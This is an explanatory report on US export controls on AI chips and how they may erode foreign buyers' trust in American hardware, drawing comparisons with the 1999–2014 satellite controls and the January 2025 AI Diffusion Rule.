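# US export controls on AI chips and trust in American hardware

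## What the chip controls are and how a buyer could come to distrust American hardware

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get permission from the US government before shipping certain powerful processors to certain places or customers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS issued the first package covering AI chips on 7 October 2022 and aimed it at China, arguing that the chips would help the country's armed forces design weapons and its police run mass surveillance.

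The controls were always likely to affect countries other than China, because chips are small, traders resell them, and a company in one country can rent the computing power of chips in another. As BIS has tightened the rules, they have affected many buyers outside China, including governments and companies that the United States would like to keep as customers. When it announced its newest rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". A buyer in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo may instead conclude from the same rule that American supply is politically unreliable, meaning that deliveries, service or permission may stop for political reasons. Such a buyer can hedge, by keeping a second source or moving some workloads while still buying mainly American chips. Or the buyer can substitute, by using other chips for work that would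 otherwise have run on American ones.

### The chips and who designs them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because a model's core work is multiplying matrices and vectors, which takes a vast number of small multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. A GPU does thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits solely for matrix arithmetic. Each could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

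Nvidia leads the market, and the other large suppliers (AMD, Intel, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon that design their own chips) are also American. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-centre GPU of each year from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and found the gap narrowing, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's position. Part of the reason is that Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, the programming framework on which much AI code depends, along with libraries tuned to its own chips. A buyer who leaves Nvidia must port and test code as well as replace machines, and any estimate of the cost of switching should include that work.

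### How a control works

A control is usually a requirement to get a licence from the US before a shipment or transfer, not a ban, so how BIS reviews applications matters as much as the requirement itself. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023, BIS said it would presume denial for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It said it would presume approval for the other countries that the rule newly covered, unless the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* put the widened licence area at 43 countries. Most buyers there could expect approval but still had to wait for it.

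A chip export can require a licence because of its destination, its recipient or its purpose. A destination control depends on the country the chip is going to. Brazil and Thailand have been two such destinations since November 2026, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An end-user control depends on who receives the chip. BIS keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties to which exports need a licence, and since 2023 it has also required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in many third countries. An end-use control depends on what the chip will be used for. The 2022 package, for example, restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at high precision inside 41,600 cubic feet. These controls overlap, so a chip that needs no licence for its destination can still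 need one because of the customer or the intended use.

Which chips count is a matter of arithmetic. BIS measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers in those operations. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. So

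TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 15,800.

The main threshold is 4,800 TPP, and the H100's score is more than three times that. Multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same across number formats, because the H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each counts for half as much. The measure can also be applied to whole data centres. The November 2026 limit on remote access is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from the news site TechCrunch.

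In October 2022 BIS had combined the 4,800 figure with a second condition, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. A year later BIS concluded that chips outside the control could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density limit kept buyers from avoiding the control by buying a larger number of small chips with the same combined power. Because of these changes, some products that could be sold without a licence in September 2023 needed one by the end of November.

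### Why a chip from Seoul or Munich does not escape

TSMC makes Nvidia's main chips in Taiwan, so a rule that applied only to goods leaving the United States would miss a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments by extending US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

In the version for AI chips, BIS first asks whether the product is of a listed type, which for accelerators mostly means powerful enough to pass the thresholds, and then how it was made. A listed chip falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, so one testing machine derived from the specified US technology is enough. BIS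 assumes that such equipment is everywhere. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, BIS guidance on a sister rule about chip-making machinery let exporters presume that any chip inside a covered machine had passed through at least one US tool.

The last part of the test is destination. In 2022 the rule covered chips bound for China. BIS extended it to the larger group of licence countries in October 2023, and to the whole world in January 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). BIS has since repealed most of what it adopted that month but kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

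The US can have jurisdiction over a chip without requiring a licence to sell it. A French company needs no US licence today for an ordinary purchase of a Korean-designed accelerator made on American tools, or of an H100, but BIS could require a licence for both with a single amendment. Buying from a Korean, European or Japanese designer may bring a better price or contract, but it offers very little protection against this risk. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also tightened the checks on companies that make and package chips. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip until they can show otherwise. How they can show it depends on whether the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized" under the rules and, if it does not, on where the designer or its parent company is based,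 as Morrison Foerster explains.

That leaves China as the main source of accelerators that a buyer can in practice get without American permission. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells a line called Ascend, which it can ship without asking BIS. But its customer may still face a legal problem, particularly if that customer also does business in dollars or wants American chips later. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS published guidance that using Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, and advised prospective users to confirm first that the supplier held every authorisation required.

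Companies warned of the commercial danger early, in comments on the 2022 package that BIS summarised and answered a year later. One commenter said the United States would struggle to keep its lead through a unilateral approach that "alienates allies and trading partners". Another predicted that a broad foreign direct product rule would push manufacturers to design American content out of their goods. BIS declined to narrow the rule and replied that it was watching for signs of this. The commenters had sales to protect and were making forecasts, but the mechanism is sound. If using American tools brings a product under American control, a foreign manufacturer that wants to sell freely has a small reason to avoid each such tool.

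### Four things a buyer may fear

BIS has changed the rules for AI chips and their makers about once every five months since the first package. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment going to China |
| 17 October 2023 | Redefined the controlled chips by TPP and density; widened the licence area to some 40 countries |
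| 2 December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, more chip-making tools and new foreign direct product rules |
| 13 January 2025 | Announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement with countries in tiers |
| 16 January 2025 | Tightened checks on chip factories and packagers |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
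| 30 September 2025 | Extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones; suspended since November 2025 |
| January 2026 | Moved licences for Nvidia's H200 in China to case-by-case review |
| 19 November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote access and for five more countries; repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

BIS keeps notice of new controls short partly on purpose. When a commenter asked for longer notice, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. That is a good reason, but short notice also catches everyone else unprepared.

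The bystander faces four distinct risks. The most direct is non-delivery, where the chips never arrive even though the buyer has ordered them and perhaps built the hall and contracted for the electricity. BIS may have refused the licence, or the seller may have backed out without being legally required to. One commenter warned BIS that companies unsure of a complicated rule "over-comply" and turn down lawful business.

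Delays and conditions on delivery are more common and easier to underestimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, the best available chip becomes about 60% faster during a one-year delay. Conditions may include reports on customers, security measures, or limits on moving the hardware. BIS treats even sending a machine to a repair shop as a transfer to a new end user, which can require separate authorisation for a controlled chip in a country subject to licensing.

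The rules can also change after the purchase. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, chips already installed abroad can come to need authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. In an older case, a commenter asked BIS to let supercomputer centres and chip factories in China keep receiving spare parts, under existing exemptions, for equipment they had bought lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused because the parts were important to keeping the equipment running. A buyer in a friendly country may reasonably answer that it is not China, but the refusal still shows that the US can restrict parts for equipment that was bought lawfully.

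Whether a rule applies can also depend on negotiations in which the buyer has no part. BIS published the restriction on half-owned affiliates of listed companies on 30 September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027 but gives no substantive reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the US–China trade truce, in which Beijing suspended limits on rare earth exports in return. A third-country data-centre company with a listed Chinese shareholder has to plan around those talks.

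The last fear is losing a service that is already running. Rented computing power can be cut off the same day the rules change, along with any hospital system or tax office that depends on it, while a chip in the buyer's own building keeps working at least until something breaks. Ownership offers less protection when the equipment needs periodic licence renewals. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) specifies that a software key falls under the same control as the software or hardware it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence to use a product.

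### When distrust is worth acting on

Fear of interruption gives a buyer a reason to look elsewhere, but alternatives cost money and can fail too. A simple rule puts the two together. Let p be the probability, over the life of the equipment, that politics interrupts the American supply, and q the same probability for the alternative. Let L be the loss from an interruption and C the extra cost of the alternative for the same work. Staying American has an expected loss of p × L. Switching has one of q × L, plus C. Switching is the cheaper course when

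(p − q) × L > C.

Only the difference between suppliers counts. A buyer who thinks American supply shaky and Chinese supply just as shaky has no reason to move.

In an invented example, a company wants a computing cluster that would cost $500 million with American chips. The alternative would cost $300 million (60%) more for the same work, after accounting for slower chips, more electricity and rewritten software. An interruption would cost the company $1 billion. Switching pays only if p − q exceeds 300/1,000, meaning the American supplier's risk of failure is more than 30 percentage points higher. A buyer who puts the American risk at 15% and the alternative's at 5% should stay with American chips, because the difference is only 10 points.

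Now suppose the company moves only its most sensitive tenth, say the systems that run payments. The extra cost falls to a tenth, or $30 million, but these systems account for $400 million of the $1 billion in losses. The required gap is 30/400, or 7.5 points, so the same buyer with a gap of 10 points should make the move. Moving the other nine tenths would cost an extra $270 million and protect $600 million, which requires a gap of 45 points. If the gap is between 7.5 and 45 points, it makes sense to move only the sensitive tenth.

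Distrust should therefore show first in small, sensitive workloads, long before it noticeably reduces American sales. The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds wherever the potential losses are concentrated in a small share of the computing. However, a second supplier brings fixed costs, such as engineers who know its software. If these were $20 million, the small move would need a gap of 12.5 points, and a company with a modest cluster might never find it worthwhile. Governments and very large firms can spread the fixed cost, so they are more likely to hedge early.

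The loss L can also vary with how much warning the company gets. If the company could count on a year's warning, and that halved its loss from an interruption, the gap needed for a full switch would double to 60 points without any change in the probabilities. Predictable rules can therefore keep a customer from switching even when it expects them to tighten.

### What counts as evidence, and of what

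Outsiders can't observe a buyer's estimate of p directly, so they have to infer it from what the buyer does, and some acts are better evidence than others. Statements are the weakest evidence. A minister who complains about dependence on American chips spends nothing, and may be bargaining for an easier licence. A published strategy commits officials a little further. A budget is stronger evidence because the money could have been used for something else, though governments sometimes announce funds they never spend. A signed contract is stronger still, provided it is a purchase and not a memorandum of understanding. The strongest evidence is alternative chips installed and doing work that American chips would otherwise have done.

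A drawback of the ranking is that the best evidence arrives last. Clusters take a year or more to plan and build, so the absence of Chinese chips in Brazil a few weeks after a new rule is almost no evidence about Brazilian trust. Limited supply can also hide distrust, since a buyer cannot install chips that Huawei is unable to deliver. Distrust can even look like loyalty for a while, because a customer who expects tighter rules next year may buy more American chips this year.

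Even when good evidence shows that a buyer has moved away from American suppliers, the export controls may not be the cause. Tariffs and trade disputes give governments reasons to avoid American suppliers in general. US law lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad, and European officials worried about that before any chip controls existed. Alternatives also get cheaper. In the invented example, a fall in the price premium from 60% to 20% lowers the gap needed for a full switch from 30 points to 10, so a buyer whose trust has not changed may still switch. Many governments also want a chip or cloud industry for its own sake, and China is the clearest case. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* recounts that the Chinese government set out in 2014 to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030.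 That was eight years before the first package of AI chip controls. The controls may have sped up that effort, but it would be wrong to count all of it as a reaction to them.

How a buyer responds often indicates its motive. A European ministry that moves its files from an American cloud to a European one running Nvidia chips has dealt with the data-access problem but is still almost as exposed to export controls. A company that uses Chinese chips for routine, easily interrupted work is probably trying to save money. A company is much more likely to be reacting to an export rule if it pays extra to run its payment system on Chinese chips shortly after the rule hit its country, while similar firms in unaffected countries do not.

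## Communications satellites, 1999 to 2014

The satellite controls of 1999 are the best-known earlier case of a US export control aimed at China that also affected other customers. Critics of the chip controls still cite them. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that since the 1980s officials have underestimated other nations' ability to find substitutes, and that the same is true of AI chips.

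The United States had regulated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period since 1976. In March 1996 President Clinton moved control of them to the Commerce Department, chiefly for commercial reasons, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite from the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese analysis of the crash and suggested other possible causes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause, and that the companies did not have the licence they needed. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket.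 Several officials in Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite rules.

In October 1998 Clinton signed Public Law 105-261, the Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, which put all commercial satellites and related items on the US Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The State Department runs that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the EAR. Because a statute made the change, no president could reverse it alone. Satellites and their parts became the only goods with civilian uses that Congress required the government by law to control as arms.

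### What the rules meant for an allied buyer

The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) covered every spacecraft except the International Space Station, along with components, fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. The controls still applied to a part after its sale, so a French manufacturer that put one American component into a satellite needed American permission to sell that satellite to a third country. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), no other country controlled foreign satellites in this way.

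American engineers also needed a technical assistance agreement before they could help a foreign customer, even if they planned to use only public information. Companies could not begin technical talks or take part in bidding until they had one, and the Air Force Research Laboratory found that the average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Companies needed separate approval to send technical data to an insurer. For sales large enough to require notice to Congress, some companies said that the foreign customer would not sign until Congress had cleared the sale, but Congress could not receive notice until the customer had signed.

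The Defense Department had to monitor every stage of a launch outside NATO and a short list of other allies, from design discussions to the return of equipment, at the American exporter's expense. The State Department reserved the power to impose the same conditions on any destination, including those allies. One company put the cost of monitoring at more than $300,000. Overseas meetings could require 45 days' notice, which was a particular problem when a satellite had a fault and the customer wanted an explanation.

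Outright refusals were rare. Between 2003 and 2006 the government denied 0.8% to 1.4% of the surveyed companies' applications each year, and only about a quarter of those denials concerned allies. Allied buyers had more reason to worry that a satellite would arrive late, or that the American engineers would be unable to discuss it with them, than that it would never arrive.

### Satellites without American parts

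The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. A satellite with no American components was supposed to be outside the State Department's jurisdiction, which would let the maker sell it to China or launch it on a Chinese rocket.

The known customers were mostly Chinese. *Alcatel wins Chinese satellite contract* (2005) describes Chinasat 6B, a television satellite for a Chinese operator, as the fourth ITAR-free satellite Alcatel had built for Chinese customers or for launch by China. SatNews (2009) also lists Apstar 6, Chinasat 9 and Apstar 7 among China's orders from the company. APT, a Hong Kong operator, ordered Apstar 7 in October 2009 for €128.5 million, and SpaceNews reported that it would replace a satellite Loral had built before the rules tightened. This is a clear case of a French product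 replacing an American one, but APT was the kind of customer the controls were meant to restrict, so the sale is poor evidence of whether buyers in Europe or Latin America trusted American hardware.

Avoiding American parts added only about 6% to the cost of a telecommunications satellite, according to Thales Alenia officials cited in *China Launches New Communications Satellite*. The difference arose mainly because American component makers had active production lines and lower unit costs. For Apstar 7, it would be some €7 million. If a supply interruption would cost the buyer as much as the satellite, the premium is worth paying when American supply is more than 6 percentage points likelier to fail than the alternative. An operator that wanted a Chinese launch was almost certain to be refused American parts, so it could easily justify the premium. An operator using a European rocket mainly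 risked delay, which made the premium much harder to justify.

Some evidence suggests that allies also removed American parts. The European Space Agency (ESA) spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, and a star tracker, which determines a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, was then redesigned with French components instead of American ones. American companies also told the government that ESA had directed European firms to non-American suppliers and had paid for competing products. These are sellers' accounts of their customers' motives. However, the star tracker is a specific substitution, and it happened in a part of the market where American firms sold components to allies with whom they had no dispute.

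According to Hoffner, the State Department investigated and found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable model in the ITAR-free line, had never been free of controlled American parts. Some American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had not obtained the licences they needed and were later fined. Buyers who had paid for independence from American rules had depended on export paperwork at companies several steps down the supply chain. By 2013 Thales Alenia had dropped the line. China, meanwhile, was learning to do without American or European suppliers. In 2018 it launched Apstar 6C, a Chinese-built replacement for the French-built Apstar 6, according to SpaceWar's *China's communication satellites occupy niche in world market* (2018).

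### The reversal of 2013 and 2014

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State, which had the most responsibility for the rules, wanted them changed. They told Congress that treating ordinary communications satellites as munitions handicapped American manufacturers and brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". They also said the rules hurt intelligence gathering, because the US government learns less about what other countries are building when foreign manufacturers stop buying American parts.

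The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 allowed the move back to Commerce, which took effect in November 2014. Most commercial satellites and their parts went into new EAR categories, known as 9x515, while military and intelligence satellites stayed on the munitions list. The new rules made sales to allies easier, but the ban on China remained, and it applied to any American content, however minor, even inside a foreign satellite. Hoffner thinks the reform was politically possible because it conceded nothing to China and because falling government space budgets had made commercial sales more important to the industry.

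### How much business the controls cost

The most-cited evidence is a mandatory survey that BIS ran in early 2007 for the Air Force Research Laboratory's study. BIS sent it to 274 American space companies and business units, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, mainly because processing was slow. That was about 1% of the industry's total revenue but, by Hoffner's calculation, 17% of its foreign sales.

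The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out contracts that companies never bid for, and 16% of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future. But every respondent was a seller with an interest in looser rules, and nobody asked the customers why they had bought elsewhere. A company that lost a contract on price could easily blame the licence. Other estimates do little to settle the matter. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is around $2 billion a year, over three times the survey's average of $588 million. BIS repeated the survey on a much larger scale for its *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), which drew 3,780 responses, 995 of them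 from exporters of space products. In that survey, 257 respondents said the controls had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products, though they too were describing other people's decisions.

Market share looks more objective, but the answer depends on what one counts. The 2007 study gave three series for the American share:

| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
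|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue (from 1996) | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched (from 1994) | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only (from 1994) | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The American share fell by 21, 19 or 10 percentage points, depending on the series. The revenue series includes government satellites, so it partly reflects military budgets. The second series counts every commercial communications satellite equally, including the dozens of small ones that American companies built for the Iridium and Globalstar networks in the late 1990s. The American share was bound to fall once those networks were in orbit. The third series counts only the large satellites that stay above one point on the equator. It is the best guide to how American manufacturers were competing for ordinary commercial orders, and it shows the smallest decline.

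The timing also weakens the case against the controls. A satellite usually takes at least three years from order to launch, and both revenue and launches are counted in the launch year. Many satellites launched in 1999–2001 were therefore ordered before the law changed, yet 11 of the 21 points lost in the revenue series, and 6 of the 10 lost in the geostationary series, were lost by the end of 2001. Hoffner also points out that many satellites launched in 1996–1998 had been ordered under ITAR in the early 1990s, so the figures for those years also reflect sales made under the controls.

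Hoffner's preferred explanation for the fall is the collapse of the telecommunications boom, when Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled a large planned constellation. This accounts for much of the drop in the count of all satellites, because American manufacturers depended more on such networks. It is a weaker explanation for geostationary satellites, because the American share of those also fell, and a slump that cut every manufacturer's orders by the same proportion would have left shares unchanged.

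European industrial policy could explain part of that remainder. European governments invested directly in their manufacturers' commercial products, and those manufacturers introduced three new basic satellite models in the five years before the 2007 study, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. Some of the European spending was a reaction to ITAR, as the star tracker suggests, but the governments also wanted jobs and a space industry of their own. For comparison, American rocket makers' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40% to 20% over roughly the same years, and the study attributed that mainly to price competition and the end of the constellation launches.

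Hoffner's strongest figure is that the American share of manufacturing revenue had recovered to 69% by 2013, before the rules were relaxed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ITAR was driving the industry out of the world market. The figure is not quite decisive because the series includes government satellites, and a few expensive military launches can raise the American share even if no foreign customers return. The controls probably did cost American companies sales, especially the smaller component makers, but the evidence does not show that they caused most of the decline in market share. The smaller component makers spent nearly 8% of their foreign sales on compliance, compared with about 1% for the largest firms.

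### A better-designed study of lost customers

The satellite studies had no comparison group, so they could not show what would have happened without the controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed paper first circulated as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, has one. It covers export controls on named Chinese customers across many industries. The researchers collected 732 Chinese entities from the Entity List and two related BIS lists, and used supply-chain records to find their American suppliers. They compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before a customer was first listed to three years after. The comparison companies had not yet been affected, or never were. This design, a stacked difference-in-differences, removes the effects of shocks that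 hit both groups alike, such as a recession or a broad tariff.

In the weeks after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for the 156 companies in the share-price sample. Their revenues fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms, though investment held up. They did not make up the loss elsewhere, and the study found no increase in their customers in the United States or allied countries in the three years after a listing. The Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

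The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not lost sales. The revenue and employment analysis may exaggerate the damage because, when a Chinese customer was listed several times, it kept the case only if the first listing had also produced the supplier's worst share-price reaction. This excluded 17 of 156 cases. The reported results with those cases included are similar but noisier.

The most telling result for third-country buyers is that affected American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable firms did, perhaps because they feared resale to a listed company or expected further controls. The study found no similar loss of customers in Europe or the rest of Asia, but its method could easily miss one. If a German buyer comes to distrust all American suppliers, the affected firms and the comparison firms both lose business, and the difference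 between them stays near zero.

### Why the satellite record may understate the problem for chips

Satellite buyers who disliked American rules in 1999 could turn to European manufacturers, which built 9% of the commercial communications satellites launched in 1994–1998 and 23% of those launched in 2002–2006. These manufacturers could offer a comparable product for a few per cent more, and could at least try to remove the American parts. AI chip buyers have no established allied supplier of that kind. To escape the foreign direct product rule, a new supplier would have to remove American tools from its factories, which is much harder than replacing a component in a satellite.

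*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from the satellite case that controls can delay a rival but seldom stop it for good, and that they work better when production is concentrated in a few places. That concentration also makes it harder for friendly buyers to switch suppliers. A company in Europe or Asia may distrust American chips as much as any satellite operator distrusted ITAR and still buy them for years, so steady sales are weaker evidence of trust for chips than they were for satellites.

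## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted 18 allies and partners and capped sales to nearly everyone else. The rule thus sorted buyers into groups, whereas the satellite controls had reached allied buyers mainly through American parts and engineers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, puts the number of capped countries at 120, including Israel, India and Singapore. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the caps never took effect in practice.

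### A worldwide licence with exceptions

The rule starts by requiring a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips "to or within any destination worldwide" (the text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Its other chip provisions set out who could avoid that requirement and how BIS would treat those who could not.

The favoured 18 were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not, without permission, pass them to companies from outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. Eligibility depended on the location of the buyer's head office as well as that of the data centre. A company with its head office in Poland would have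 needed a licence for a large order for a site in Frankfurt. A German company without special status would have needed permission from BIS to move its chips to Warsaw.

For China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS kept its presumption of denial. For the countries in between, it would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. The cap covered the three years to the end of 2027. An H100 scores 15,832 TPP, the figure National Law Review (2026) uses, so the cap comes to

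790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

India had the same cap on AI chips as Malta. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security. Without such an arrangement, companies in the same country competed for a single allowance, and an early large order could leave nothing for the next buyer. Licences for these chips would generally last one year, compared with four for most goods, which is short for a buyer still building its data centre.

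| Limit | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government arrangement | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Trusted national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Trusted national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The exception for small orders let any buyer outside the embargoed countries receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the country's cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a February 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price the exception covered about $42 million of chips per buyer per year, enough for most universities, hospitals and banks.

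Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to become trusted data-centre operators, or "validated end users". Those with headquarters in the United States or the 18 favoured countries could get a universal authorisation, which let them build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, which was more than the whole country's cap, and none of them would have counted towards that cap.

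A company from a capped country could apply for a national authorisation, one country at a time, with the limits shown in the table. Applicants had to meet US government security standards, accept on-site reviews and report their customers twice a year. They also had to show that they no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment, so a company that kept a few racks of Huawei chips as a backup could lose its ability to place large orders for American chips. The authorisation also depended on an arrangement between the two governments. BIS could revoke it if either side withdrew, so a dispute between them could cost an operator its authorisation even if it had met every condition.

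The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and all a thief needs to run a copy. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and would presume denial for users headquartered outside the favoured group. Published weights were exempt, as were those of closed models weaker than the best published one. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on controlled chips. An Indian company that trained such a model on Nvidia hardware in India would have needed US permission to send the weights to a branch in Singapore, unless it published them.

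### The case for reaching past China

BIS's first concern was diversion. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that earlier rules left exports to many destinations uncontrolled, and chips could pass through those countries to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had risen quickly among the importers of advanced American chips. BIS could not inspect every data centre in such countries. In CSIS's reading, BIS acknowledged this limit by imposing the caps, which would leave fewer spare chips to divert.

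Officials also wanted to influence where companies built data centres. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier (the most capable) models in the United States and closely allied countries. Without intervention, cloud companies build where they find cheap electricity, quick permits and subsidies, and Washington may not want the most powerful models trained or stored in those places. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, later told Tom's Hardware in *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the main goal was to have as much of the world's AI computing as possible in data centres "that we trust". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength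 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the harms that concerned officials.

The same document presents the rule as a way to spread American technology. It states that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fall below the small-order limit, and it promises trusted operators a status "granted on a global and enduring basis". The rule was an improvement for buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023 and would have been able to buy small quantities without one. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of questions and answers, said the three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, which was a sensible answer to the problem of short notice.

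The worldwide requirement also gave the government bargaining power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that BIS could use exemptions from it to make data-centre companies track and report where their chips were. The American AI developer Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule, calling it essential to competition with China. Anthropic is a chip buyer in a favoured country, and the caps would have applied to buyers elsewhere.

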